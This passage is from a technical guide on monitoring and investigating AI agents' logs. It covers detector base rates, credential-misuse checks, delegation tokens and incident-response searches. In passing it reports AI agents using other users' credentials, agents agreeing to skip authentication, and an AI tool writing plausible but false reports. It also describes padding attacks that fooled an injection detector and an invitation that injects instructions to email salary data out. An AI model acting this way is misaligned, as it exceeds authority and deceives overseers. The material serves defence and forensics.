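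New tools made matters worse. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from this detector, so that every tool looked new, its false-positive rate rose from 19 to 66 per cent. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, although one of the same designs was almost perfect when trained on AgentDojo itself. Apparently they had learned how each benchmark's authors wrote their texts. They were also easy to deceive, since adding 1,200 characters to the attacker's text cut the detector's recall from 77 to 3 per cent. (Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the longer attacks would still have worked on the agent.)

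AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did much better on AgentDojo without any training on either benchmark. It gives an AI model the user's request and the agent's actions, and has it judge whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. The result favours judging actions against the task over learning what attacks look like. However, AlignmentCheck still raised too many false alarms. At a 2 per cent attack rate, its precision with an open model was about 10 per cent on AgentDojo and 7 per cent on AgentDrift. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was 32 per cent on AgentDojo but only 5 per cent on AgentDrift.

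### One label among a million events

Relevant events are rarer still when the detector labels single events. Suppose a log holds 1,000,000 events, of which 200 are relevant, and the detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent:

- It labels 180 of the 200 relevant events.
- It also labels 1 per cent of the other 999,800 events, which is 9,998.
- Of the 10,178 labelled events, 180 are relevant, or 1.8 per cent.

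At the rates Anthropic measured for its full check, 83 per cent recall and a 0.4 per cent false-positive rate, 4 per cent of the labels would be correct. For half the labels to be correct at 90 per cent recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.018 per cent.

Axelsson made this argument about ordinary computers in 1999. He assumed a small site with a million audit records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions, and this prediction fits agents well.

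A label that is wrong 98 times out of 100 can still be useful in a search. One event in 5,000 is relevant in the full log, compared with about one in 57 among the labelled events. At ten seconds per event, a person could review all 10,178 labelled events in 28 hours, while the full million would take almost four months without a break. A responder who combines the label with others will need far less time. But the label does not prove misconduct, and nobody should shut down an agent or accuse its operator based on this label alone.

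### Unusual and harmful

An event can be unusual without being harmful. Once a year, the shop's auditors ask for a full customer list, and the support agent exports it. The export has a surprisal of 11 bits and falls outside the standard scope for support tickets, but the agent's employer wanted it. An AI model given the auditors' request would probably not flag the export.

A harmful session can also look normal. A fraudster reports a delivered parcel as lost, and the agent looks up the order, refunds €40 and sends a reply. These are the most common steps in the agent's history, its scope allows them, and they fit the ticket. None of the three methods would label this session, because the customer lied and the agent did what it was supposed to do. The shop might find the fraud by comparing refunds with the courier's delivery records.

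A label should therefore describe what the detector measured. "Rare after an order lookup, 11 bits" or "tool not in the task's scope" gives a responder something to check. "Suspicious" mixes rarity with harm, and a reader may well take it for a finding of wrongdoing.

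## Annotating improper use of credentials

A credential is what a person or program presents to a service to gain access. A password is a secret that the holder shares with the service. An API key is a long fixed string that usually identifies a program and may work for years. A token is a string that an identity provider issues for a limited time, usually with a list of permissions. A service account is an account for a program instead of a person, with its own passwords, keys or tokens.

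A credential is valid if the service recognises it, it hasn't expired, nobody has revoked it and it carries permission for the request. Its use is proper only if this agent had the authority to use it for this purpose. Services generally check validity alone. In the refund example, the database's access log might contain this line:

```text
2026-10-05T14:02:11Z auth=ok account=nightly-report token=tok-58c op=customers.export
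```

The nightly job produces the same log line every night, except for the hour. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls such a request "authenticated-but-unattributed" because the credential is valid but nobody can trace the request to a task that a person authorised. According to the survey, this is more dangerous than a request without credentials because it looks legitimate. In its analysis of the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, Elastic warns that an attacker's commands may also appear under a legitimate service account.

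An agent can complete its task correctly with the wrong credential. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in AppWorld, a simulated environment in which 99 users have accounts for shopping, email and payments. In 29 runs, the agent passed its task's official check while using another user's token. In one of these runs, it bought the requested earbuds with the other user's saved card and passed all nine tests. The study found these runs by decoding the token in every call and comparing its owner with the person who had set the task.

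### Five checks

Comparing owners is one of five checks that a detector can make:

| Check | What the detector compares | Label if they don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The agent's identity with the holder in the credential register | Borrowed |
| Task | The permission that the call used, and its arguments, with the task's scope | Excessive for the task |
| Delegation | The time and permission of the call with each grant in the delegation chain | Expired delegation, or no delegation on record |
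| Place and time | The machine, network address and hour with those on record for the credential | Used from an unexpected place |
| Origin | The credential's identifier with those in earlier tool results | Found during the task |

A single "misuse" flag would hide what the responder has to do next. If an agent found a token in a file during its task, somebody has to replace the token and remove it from the file. If the delegation had expired, the cause may be slow revocation. The detector should run all five checks even if one fails, and record "not judged" where a field is missing.

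The task check concerns the permission a call used, which may be much less than the credential allows. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) classifies 37 risks that arise when AI systems hold machine identities. One is that tokens have broader permissions than the work requires, because developers grant these for convenience and never narrow them. A detector that labelled every call made with such a token might label most of the log, so it is better to record the excess permissions once, in the credential register. The call's arguments also matter, because the same credential and permission can be used to send an ordinary email or to send financial projections to an outsider at an unusual hour (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026).

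The delegation check traces the agent's permission back to a person. At each step, someone with the right to grant the permission must have done so, and the grant must still have been in force at the time of the call. An unexpired token doesn't prove this. Suppose a customer withdraws a refund request at 13:50, and the agent pays the refund at 14:10 with a token valid until 15:00. The payment service accepts the token, although the agent's authority to pay the refund ended when the customer withdrew the request.

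*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that withdrawing a permission must interrupt agents already at work. The log should therefore record both when somebody withdrew the permission and when the withdrawal reached the service, since the delay may not be the agent's fault. An agent may also have received the same permission through two people. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a proposal that keeps access to a shared agent open while at least one independent delegation chain remains valid. Under such a rule, a detector has to check every chain before it adds "expired delegation".

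Elastic has prebuilt rules that check where credentials are used. They trigger when a long-term AWS key is used from a network address for the first time, or when several addresses use the same token. Agents often run in short-lived containers whose addresses change, so these rules could produce many false labels. A workload identity, which the cloud platform uses to confirm which program is running, is a more stable basis for comparison.

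### The refund export

Suppose that the nightly job runs at 02:00 on a reporting server, and that the support agent read the configuration file in event `ev-7724`. The checks then give these results:

| Check | The agent's call | On record | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | `support-agent-7` | `tok-58c` belongs to `nightly-report` | Borrowed |
| Task | Export of the whole customer table | Look up one customer's orders, issue one refund | Excessive for the task |
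| Delegation | Support lead → ticket router → support agent | No grant of export permission | No delegation on record |
| Place and time | Support server, 14:02 | Reporting server, 02:00 | Used from an unexpected place |
| Origin | `tok-58c` | The same token in the result of `ev-7724` | Found during the task |

The evidence from these five labels overlaps. A support agent that uses the nightly token will almost always do so from the wrong server, so the place label adds little information here. The origin label adds more because it identifies the file that exposed the token.

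The label "borrowed" doesn't by itself indicate misconduct, since the nightly job's owner may have lent the token. In that case, the owner check would still add the label, but the delegation check would find the loan. A responder can exclude approved loans by searching for events labeled both "borrowed" and "no delegation on record". The supervisor's request in the ticket's attachment might justify looking at other customers' charges, but it wouldn't entitle the support agent to use `tok-58c`.

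### Hard cases

Permission to read a file does not include permission to use a password found in it. But developers often supply credentials to coding agents through a project's `.env` file. A read looks the same whether or not the credentials in the file were meant for the agent, so the register has to list which files supply credentials to which agents. A token from the project's own `.env` then passes the origin check, while one from another team's configuration file is labeled as improper use.

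The label should apply only if the agent used the credential. In a study by So and colleagues, the main configuration of a shared memory built from 763 logins returned another user's credential for 84.7 per cent of the apps the tasks required. Labelling every such appearance would be useless, because agents rarely acted on these credentials. A DeepSeek model used another user's token in none of 60 runs with one wording of the notes and in three of 60 with another.

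Misuse became common in a stress test in which the agent's memory lacked the user's own credential and presented someone else's as the user's. Each of the seven models used that credential in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. The test shows how bad misuse can get and doesn't estimate how often it happens. Naming the credential's owner in each note reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, but much of the misuse returned when notes named the wrong owner. A detector should therefore take the owner from the identity provider's register, not from the agent's notes.

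An agent can use a user's own token for a task the user never requested. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains text telling the assistant to send the user's salary information to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the owner, place and origin checks all pass. The delegation check also passes if the user once gave the assistant general access to salary data and email. Only the task check can catch the problem, because summarising meetings requires neither salary data nor email. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for somebody else.

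What a check can detect also depends on where it runs. A gateway in front of the email service receives only a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either block all outside email or let this message through. A detector that can read the harness log can connect the message to the invitation.

If ten agents use one service account, the owner check passes for all ten and can't identify which one acted. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite a finding by the security company Entro Labs that 45.6 per cent of teams rely on shared API keys when agents authenticate to each other. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* describes the same limit in a commercial audit log, which identifies most of Datadog's own agents but can't distinguish a customer-built agent from any other use of the same API key or service account. A harness that records its session number can make it possible to identify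 which agent made the calls that pass through it. For other calls, the owner check should return "not judged".

A sub-agent may inherit all of its parent's permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent with its parent's token could perform all 8,100, while one with a token narrowed to its subtask could perform 1.5 on average. Both numbers follow largely from the design of the simulation, but they show how much an inherited token can expose. Inheritance also makes the labels less reliable. If the parent may issue refunds, a sub-agent whose only job is to translate a reply can issue one too, and a detector that compares the call with the parent's task will not flag it. To catch this, the harness also has to record the scope of the subtask.

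Agents can also gain permissions by asking for help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent to act for it, or launches a new agent that has the permission. Each agent then uses only its own credential, so the owner check finds nothing. The detector can instead work out which permissions *P* every member of the chain holds:

permitted = *P*(person) ∩ *P*(first agent) ∩ … ∩ *P*(last agent)

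Suppose the support lead may read, refund and export, the support agent may read and refund, and a reporting agent may read and export. If the support agent asks the reporting agent for an export, the reporting agent's token allows it. But reading is the only permission all three share, so the detector annotates the export with "no delegation on record". A shop may want exceptions, such as a payment agent that pays on behalf of agents that can't. Each exception needs a recorded grant that lists the requests the agent may accept.

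### Identities and tokens that the checks need

The owner check needs a separate identity for each agent, and the delegation check works best with short-lived tokens limited to one task. The tokens should also name both the user and the agent acting for them. OAuth Token Exchange, a published internet standard, allows a program to trade one token for another that contains both names. For the refund ticket, it could work like this:

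1. The support lead logs in and assigns the ticket, and the harness receives a token for the lead.
2. The harness sends this token and the agent's own token to the identity provider, and requests permission to read orders and issue refunds.
3. The identity provider checks that the lead holds these permissions and that this agent may act for the lead.
4. The identity provider issues a new token that names both and expires after 15 minutes.
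5. The order service records both names with each call.

In simplified form, the new token contains these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "support-lead",
  "act": {"sub": "support-agent-7"},
  "scope": "orders.read refunds.issue",
  "task": "ticket-48213",
  "exp": "2026-10-05T14:15:00Z"
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) is the person whose authority the token carries, and `act` (actor) is the agent that uses it. The `task` field is the shop's own addition. If the agent hands work to a sub-agent, another token exchange can add the sub-agent as the new actor and narrow the permissions.

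Datadog similarly records both the agent and the user when one of its own agents acts for someone. The agent's details go into the ordinary user fields, and the person's go into separate "delegator" fields. Searching only the ordinary user fields for a person's ID misses everything that agents did on their behalf, so a responder has to search the delegator fields too.

The harness should carry out the exchange, because a model may agree to exceptions to the rules. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment in which two agents agreed to skip authentication in one direction, against their stated policy. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* reviews some designs in which an intermediary keeps the service credentials and the agent never receives them. In those designs, the audit log should label any event in which the agent itself presents a service credential.

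A token may also name the right agent while somebody else uses it. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that operators can easily copy agents, and that a service can't distinguish the original from a copy with the same credential. Binding a token to one workload makes a stolen token useless elsewhere. In Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, this protection held unless the attacker could also present the workload's identity.

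Delegation chains that cross company boundaries are harder to record. *A2ABreak* (2026) finds that A2A, a protocol agents use to hand tasks to each other, passes on neither the original requester's identity nor the delegation chain. An agent in the middle can also keep a forwarded credential and reuse it later. The paper recommends a signed token that carries the chain, such as one from OAuth Token Exchange. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cautions that signed tokens alone do not establish a complete chain.

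Without these foundations, some questions have no answer:

| Missing | What the log might show | What a responder can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent identities | `shop-service` exported the table | Whether an agent borrowed the credential |
| Short-lived tokens for one task | A key with broad permissions, valid for a year | Whether the authority had ended |
| Both names in the token | Only the agent, or only the person | Who requested the action, or who carried it out |
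| A credential register | `tok-58c` | Who owned the token and who can revoke it |

If the support agent and the nightly job had shared one account and one key, the export would have passed the owner check. The place and origin checks would have had little to compare, because both programs would have used the key legitimately.

Many organisations are probably in this position. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) reports from his work as head of AWS's customer incident response team that credentials created for AI systems never appear in responders' inventories. When an attacker compromises one, responders can't tell what it could reach, what its normal use looks like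 or how to revoke it. Saul recommends that every such identity have a human owner and a tested plan for revoking it.

### Recording a credential without its secret

A log full of working tokens would be a target for thieves, so each record should identify the credential without containing it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the authorisation token used, but its sample record has a field only for the token's permissions. Permissions are safe to store, but if two tokens have the same permissions, they don't show which one was used.

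Many issuers give each credential an identifier separate from the secret, such as `tok-58c`, which a responder can look up in the register but nobody can use to open the database. Some logs instead keep the last four characters of the secret, which different tokens can share. Upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits allow 62⁴ possible endings, or about 14.8 million, so among 10,000 random tokens about three pairs would have the same ending. An organization that issues short-lived tokens will soon reach that number.

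If the issuer provides no identifier, the harness can compute a keyed hash of the secret, as it does for personal identifiers. A full record might look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "ev-7731",
  "credential": {
    "id": "tok-58c",
    "type": "access token",
    "grant": "gr-204",
    "issued_to": "nightly-report",
    "permissions": ["customers.export"],
    "expires": "2026-10-06T03:00:00Z",
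    "keyed_hash": "7b1e..."
  }
}
```

The `grant` field stays the same when a token is renewed. An eight-hour session with 15-minute tokens uses 32 tokens, and a responder can find them all by searching for the grant.

The keyed hash also helps the detector check where a credential came from. Before the harness redacts a tool result, it hashes each string that looks like a credential and stores the hash with the event. When the agent later uses a credential, the detector searches the session for the same hash, and in the refund case finds it at `ev-7724`. The search fails if the harness didn't recognise the token in the file or if the file contained it in encoded form, so a missing match is weak evidence that the agent got the credential properly. Kurtz and Krawiecka also want a record of every credential request and approval. These records can help catch tokens that the hash search misses,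 because an agent that uses a token it never requested may well have found it somewhere.

### Reasons for a decision, and their cost

When software allows or refuses a call, the log should include the reason. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends recording the rule that matched, any risk score and whether a person approved the call. In its calendar example, the record of the refused email also lists the untrusted content that influenced the request, so the user can contest the refusal. Reasons for allowed calls are just as useful. If the export's record gave the reason as "valid token with export permission", a responder would know at once that the rule hadn't checked whether the token belonged to the agent.

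A reason or a signature doesn't prove what a person wanted. The survey notes that a signed chain can show that a key holder passed on authority, but not that the person at the start of the chain understood and intended the specific action.

Estimates of how long the checks take vary widely. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 2.6 microseconds per decision on a laptop, which they consider negligible compared with the time a model takes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that full policy reasoning may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds per call and could become a bottleneck. Over a session of 1,000 calls, the checks would add 2.6 milliseconds in total at the first rate, or 100 seconds at 100 milliseconds per call.

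Much of this difference comes from what each check does. Dantuluri and Sundi's prototype verifies a signature, checks for revocation, confirms the holder and applies fixed limits. The survey's estimate includes judging whether the call fits the task and determining where its arguments came from. The 2.6-microsecond figure also comes from a small prototype whose developers work for VotalAI, which sells such controls. Neither check delays the agent if the annotations are added after the call.

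Researchers also disagree about what remains to be solved. Dantuluri and Sundi consider the individual techniques mature and think the remaining work is to combine them. The survey considers the token format easier than deciding which permissions to grant, because no standard translates a request such as "sort out this customer's refund" into permissions that a service can enforce. If the agent's own model does the translation, an attacker who manipulates the model can obtain more permissions. The survey also doubts that the incentives are adequate, because companies that operate tools would pay for the checks while much of the benefit would go to the companies that deploy agents.

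Kurtz and Krawiecka propose a roadmap for giving more than half of an organisation's highest-risk AI identities cryptographic credentials within a year, but they acknowledge that no long-term study has tested it. There is also little research on the subject. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers under identity and credential delegation.

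A team can begin with the owner and origin checks, which don't require interpreting the task. With separate agent identities, a credential register and keyed hashes, the shop could have labelled the export "borrowed" and "found during the task" within seconds.

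## Filtering agent activity during an incident

In the refund case, a responder cuts off the support agent's access at 14:10, eight minutes after the export. The labels "borrowed" and "found during the task" show how the agent got into the customer table, but not whether it sent the records anywhere or whether other agents found the same token. The responder has to search for those answers in a log far too large to read. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a 2026 warning from Gartner analyst Craig Porter that an AI system may have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates.

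The search can follow these steps:

1. Preserve the logs and the material they point to.
2. Write down the questions: which agents, what data, which credentials, and is it still going on?
3. Start from an event that is known to be bad or, failing that, from a severe label.
4. Filter the log for similar events.
5. Widen from each hit to its session, its credential and the systems it reached.
6. Group repeated actions.
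7. Search again with the names, addresses and credentials that turned up.
8. Record each explanation ruled out, and why.

Most searches go through steps 4 to 7 several times.

### Preserving the logs and asking the questions

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project of the standards body OASIS. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends that responders make forensic copies before they contain the incident by isolating systems or withdrawing access. But the agent may be sending out customer data while they make the copies.

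Some containment measures destroy evidence. Revoking `tok-58c` takes seconds and leaves the logs intact, provided somebody has saved the token's register entry. Stopping the machine the agent runs on may erase its temporary files. For agents with memory, CoSAI lists resetting the memory and purging the conversation history as containment measures, and both would remove any evidence that nobody has copied.

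The copy of the logs should include the annotations, records of which events each detector examined, the stored tool results and the access rules in force at the time. CoSAI also recommends keeping the model's raw output, because the same prompt may produce a different answer next time. Somebody also has to suspend automatic deletion. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices a gradual compromise.

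"Is it still going on?" is the most urgent of the four questions, because the answer determines how much to shut down. The questions should be worded so that they don't give away part of the answer. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested AI models on exercises for junior security analysts, and a security professional on the project noticed that many of the original questions had this problem. One asked for the address responsible for a port scan (a search for open entry points on a machine). The revised version first asked whether there was any evidence of a scan. In the refund case, "Did any customer records leave the shop?" is better than "Where did the agent send the records?" The questions also shouldn't assume an attacker, because Porter points out that there may not be one, since an agent can cause an incident while doing what its operator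 authorised.

### Three filters for the refund case

The responder already has a bad event, `ev-7731`. Without one, two credential labels would make a good start:

```text
find events
where time is between 2026-10-05 00:00 and 2026-10-05 15:00
  and label includes "borrowed"
  and label includes "no delegation on record"
sort by severity
```

This finds the export, and the next filter widens the search to everything that shares a session, a credential or a source with it:

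```text
find events
where session = "s-2291"
   or credential.grant = "gr-204"
   or resource = the file read in ev-7724
sort by time
```

The third condition finds other agents that opened the configuration file and may have copied the token. A last filter looks for customer data on its way out:

```text
find events
where time is after 2026-10-05 14:02
  and destination is outside the company
  and people_ref shares a hash with ev-7731
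group by session, destination
```

This filter finds the email containing 310 of the exported records, and would also find a second agent that had received the file and passed it on. It depends on the keyed hashes that the personal data detector stored, so it misses any outgoing message in which the detector missed the names.

SecureAuth's *Investigate agent activity* documents a similar sequence for a commercial log of agents' tool calls. A responder starts with all calls to one server, such as a code repository, then narrows by agent, running copy of that agent, action, and user or team. As in Datadog's log, the person an agent acted for appears in a separate field from the actor, so a SIEM rule based on the actor field would attribute the calls only to the coding agent. Blocked calls appear as tool errors, and if no rule permitted the call, the entry doesn't name a policy.

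The product's filter accepts readable names such as "Tool Executed", while its API uses `gateway.tool.executed`. Typing the API name into the filter returns nothing. An empty result can therefore mean the query was wrong, so it helps to test each new filter on an event it should find.

### Widening without drowning

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents did, distinguishes logs, which record what happened, from execution graphs, which link each action to the information and earlier actions it depended on. Starting from the export, an investigator can follow such a graph back to the configuration file, and perhaps to the failed order lookup that made the agent search for another way in. They can also follow it forward to the email.

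SC Media, a security trade publication, describes a response programme that applies the same idea to authority. The responder starts with the credential of the agent that acted and traces the chain of delegation back to a person. Teams that skip this may restrict the wrong identity. Responders also trace the effects of the agent's actions, because a changed database record can trigger automatic workflows in other systems before anyone notices.

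Widening the search can add too many events to review. If 40 agents read the same configuration file, and their sessions average 200 events, one step adds 8,000 events. Security researchers call this a dependency explosion. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied it in the security operations centre of a large internet company, using more than 10,000 alerts from ordinary computers. Their AI-based system starts from an alert, queries the log and pursues at most three of the resulting events. It records all the branches in a tree and marks each as new, in progress or finished, so that it can go back if a branch leads nowhere. A human responder can track branches the same way on paper. It usually helps to follow rare links first, because a token that two programs used is a better lead than a file that 40 agents read.

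Gaps in the log cause the opposite problem. In the same company, 11.4 per cent of cases lacked some log data, for example because software had merged or filtered out file events. When a query finds nothing, SherAgent loosens it step by step, for instance by dropping a file's extension or searching its parent folder. If it connects two events across a gap, it marks the link as a "potential correlation". Responders should also mark such links, so that the incident report doesn't present guesses as facts.

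Grouping similar events shortens the results. If an agent looked up 300 orders, the list needs only one row with the count, the first and last times, and an example. But a group can hide the event that matters. Suppose an agent sent 400 emails, all but one to customers. Grouping by agent and action puts them all in a single row that looks harmless. Adding destination to the grouping gives the outside address its own row, and sorting the smallest groups first puts that row at the top.

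### Combining two labels

Suppose a log holds 1,000,000 events, of which 200 are relevant. A label for departures from expected behaviour has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Most of its hits are therefore wrong, as the base-rate calculation showed. A credential label has a recall of 60 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.05 per cent. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, their rates multiply. Both labels appear on 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 per cent of the relevant events, or 108, and on 0.01 × 0.0005 of the other 999,800, or about 5. Both are missing from 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 per cent of the relevant events, or 8.

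| Search | Events found | Relevant | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure label | 10,178 | 180 | 20 | 1.8% |
| Credential label | 620 | 120 | 80 | 19% |
| Both labels | 113 | 108 | 92 | 96% |
| Either label | 10,685 | 192 | 8 | 1.8% |

Requiring both labels is the better way to start. At ten seconds per event, a responder can review the 113 events with both labels in 19 minutes, and nearly all of them are useful leads. The responder should widen from these leads next. The 507 events with only the credential label take another hour and a half to review and contain 12 relevant ones. The 10,065 events with only the departure label contain 72 relevant ones, but reviewing them takes 28 hours, and the responder may well have already found most of the 72 by widening.

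Accepting either label is better for a final check, when missing an event matters more than reading too many. The sample rule in SC Media's programme also works this way. It marks an agent's activity if the credential comes from an unexpected place, the tool isn't on the task's list, the output is far above average, or the agent makes too many further calls. If each condition independently marked 1 per cent of harmless events, the rule would mark about 39,400 of every million harmless events.

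### Detectors that fail together

Real detectors seldom make their mistakes independently, because they use the same records. A newly deployed agent may have no baseline and no entry in the credential register, so both detectors wrongly label its harmless calls. If errors were independent, the search for events with both labels would return about 5 false hits. In the worst case, every harmless event with a credential label also has a departure label, so the search returns 500 false hits and its precision falls from 96 to about 18 per cent.

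The two detectors can also miss the same events. If an old version of the harness leaves out both the task and the credential, neither detector has anything to compare. If the credential detector's 80 misses include all 20 of the departure detector's, a filter that accepts either label misses 20 events instead of 8.

Research on AI models as judges shows how large the effect can be. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

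*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, even when all ten agreed.

Choosing different models helps only somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, which supports the federal key practices' advice to cross-check with another model family. But it also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family or prompt style didn't remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that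 errors were also correlated between language models and another kind of AI judge.

None of this work concerned labels on security events, so the exact figures won't apply to them. But it does suggest that pairing an AI model's judgement with a lookup in the token register works better than pairing the judgements of two AI models. A team can check its pair of detectors by having a person review a few hundred harmless events with the credential label. If far more than 1 per cent of them also have the departure label, the errors aren't independent.

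### Events without a label

An event may lack a label because it is harmless, because the detector examined it and made a mistake, or because the detector never examined it. If the personal data scan had been down at 14:02, a filter for its label would have left out the worst event of the day. The responder should therefore check the detector's batch records before assuming that an unlabeled event is harmless.

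A more general check is to read some of the unlabelled events. Lawyers call this an elusion test when they search large collections of documents for a lawsuit. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute in which a court-appointed official had one side review a random sample of documents that the search terms hadn't found, along with those it had judged irrelevant. The software company Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier* defines the elusion rate as the share of such a sample that turns out to be relevant.

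In the example, 989,315 events have neither label. Suppose a responder reviews a random sample of 3,000 of them, which takes a little over eight hours, and finds nothing relevant. If the share of relevant events among the 989,315 were *q*, the chance of drawing none would be (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *q* is about 0.1 per cent, so the responder can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.1 per cent of these events are relevant ones the detectors missed.

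A missed share of 0.1 per cent among 989,315 events would be about 990 relevant events, roughly five times as many as the search has found. The sample is therefore consistent with the search having found anywhere from 16 per cent to all of the relevant events. Eight actually remain, and a sample of 3,000 has a 2.4 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a 95 per cent chance, the responder would have to read about 309,000 events, which would take about 860 hours.

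The test is more useful to lawyers because relevant documents are common in their collections. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which a search has found 30,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. A sample of 383 unread documents contains five relevant ones, or 1.3 per cent. Even if 3 per cent of all the unread documents were relevant, the search would have found 91 per cent of the relevant documents. The lawyers Lee and Podolny caution that an elusion rate can be reassuring in one collection but a warning in another with few relevant documents.

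When relevant events are rare, reading the full sessions around known hits is the better use of time. Suppose the 200 relevant events belong to ten sessions of 150 events each. The 108 events that have both labels will almost certainly include at least one from every session. A reviewer can then read all ten sessions, 1,500 events in total, in about four hours and find all 200 relevant events, including the eight without a label.

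Widening can't find a separate incident that no detector labelled, because it starts from a hit. Some sampling is still worthwhile for finding such incidents, preferably spread over all the agents. Sampling 20 events from each of 150 agents also gives 3,000 events, and it covers every agent.

### AI models as search assistants

An AI model can turn a question into a query, summarise a session of several hundred events and suggest where to look next. Li and colleagues report that SherAgent takes less than four minutes and costs less than ten cents per investigation, and that it saved ten security practitioners in a user study about 10 to 20 minutes per case. The model fills in prepared templates rather than writing queries freely, which keeps the searches narrow.

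The company's earlier AI tool reported a high success rate, but a manual audit in January 2026 confirmed only 64.7 per cent of its results, mainly because it had written plausible but false reports. Li and colleagues also collected 25 cases that had no solution in the logs. They chose cases the older tool had got wrong, which biases the comparison against it. In three rounds of tests, the older tool wrongly reported solving between 17 and 22 of them, and SherAgent wrongly reported solving two or three. The company now has people check ten of SherAgent's cases a day, and they have confirmed more than 96 per cent of those checked.

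Models can also flag harmless activity as malicious. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on computer logs from 51 attack and harmless scenarios. In one part of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 116 of 145 harmless log sections malicious, and GPT-5 labeled 12. The best of the five models found only seven of 19 cases in which an attacker moved from one machine to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025, and newer models probably do better, since Jajodia and colleagues found clear progress over 18 months. The causes of the false alarms are still relevant because the models reacted to unusual names and large numbers of actions, both of which are common in agents' logs.

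When the models in that test did identify an attack, their explanations were mostly accurate. A good explanation therefore helps in understanding a finding, but it doesn't prove that the finding is correct, because false alarms come with explanations too.

An assistant should therefore cite event IDs for every claim. A program can check that the events exist, but a person should open the base records behind any finding that leads to a shutdown, a breach notice or an accusation. In the refund case, that person would check the token's owner, the number of records exported and the contents of the email, which takes a few minutes. To check the claim that no other agent used the token, they should rerun the query and read it for mistakes. Like the detectors, the assistant reads text that an attacker may have written, so CoSAI suggests running such tools in isolated environments.

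### What the search ruled out

An incident usually has several possible explanations, and analysts can often use a log to rule some out more easily than to prove one. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an analyst investigating a false research summary from GPT-Researcher, an open-source program. The model might have invented the information, or somebody might have manipulated the web pages it read or poisoned the documents in its knowledge base. The log contained the research plan, the page addresses and the requests to the model, which were enough for the analyst to rule out every explanation except the poisoned documents.

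But the log didn't record which function in the program had loaded the bad document, so the analyst faced hours of reading through 1,518 candidates in the source code. Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that identified the correct candidate in each of eight test incidents. It works on programs whose code fixes the order of the steps, so it doesn't cover agents whose model decides what to do next. A builder can avoid much of this work by recording the name and version of each document as the agent retrieves it. The poisoning may also happen in an earlier run than the harm, so a responder who finds a bad document or memory entry has to search earlier sessions to find out who wrote it.

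For the refund case, the record might look like this:

| Explanation | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The nightly job's owner lent the token | No loan in the register; the owner denies it | Ruled out, 15:20 |
| Somebody used the token from another machine | The harness recorded the same call on the support server | Ruled out, 15:35 |
| Other agents used the token | None in the database log, which has a gap from 11:00 to 11:20 | Ruled out except for the gap |
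| Hidden text told the agent to export the table | Nothing in the ticket; nobody has read the attachment yet | Open |

Recording the reasons for each conclusion matters because later evidence may overturn them. For example, if twenty minutes missing from the database log turn up on a backup, a colleague can see at once which conclusion to check.

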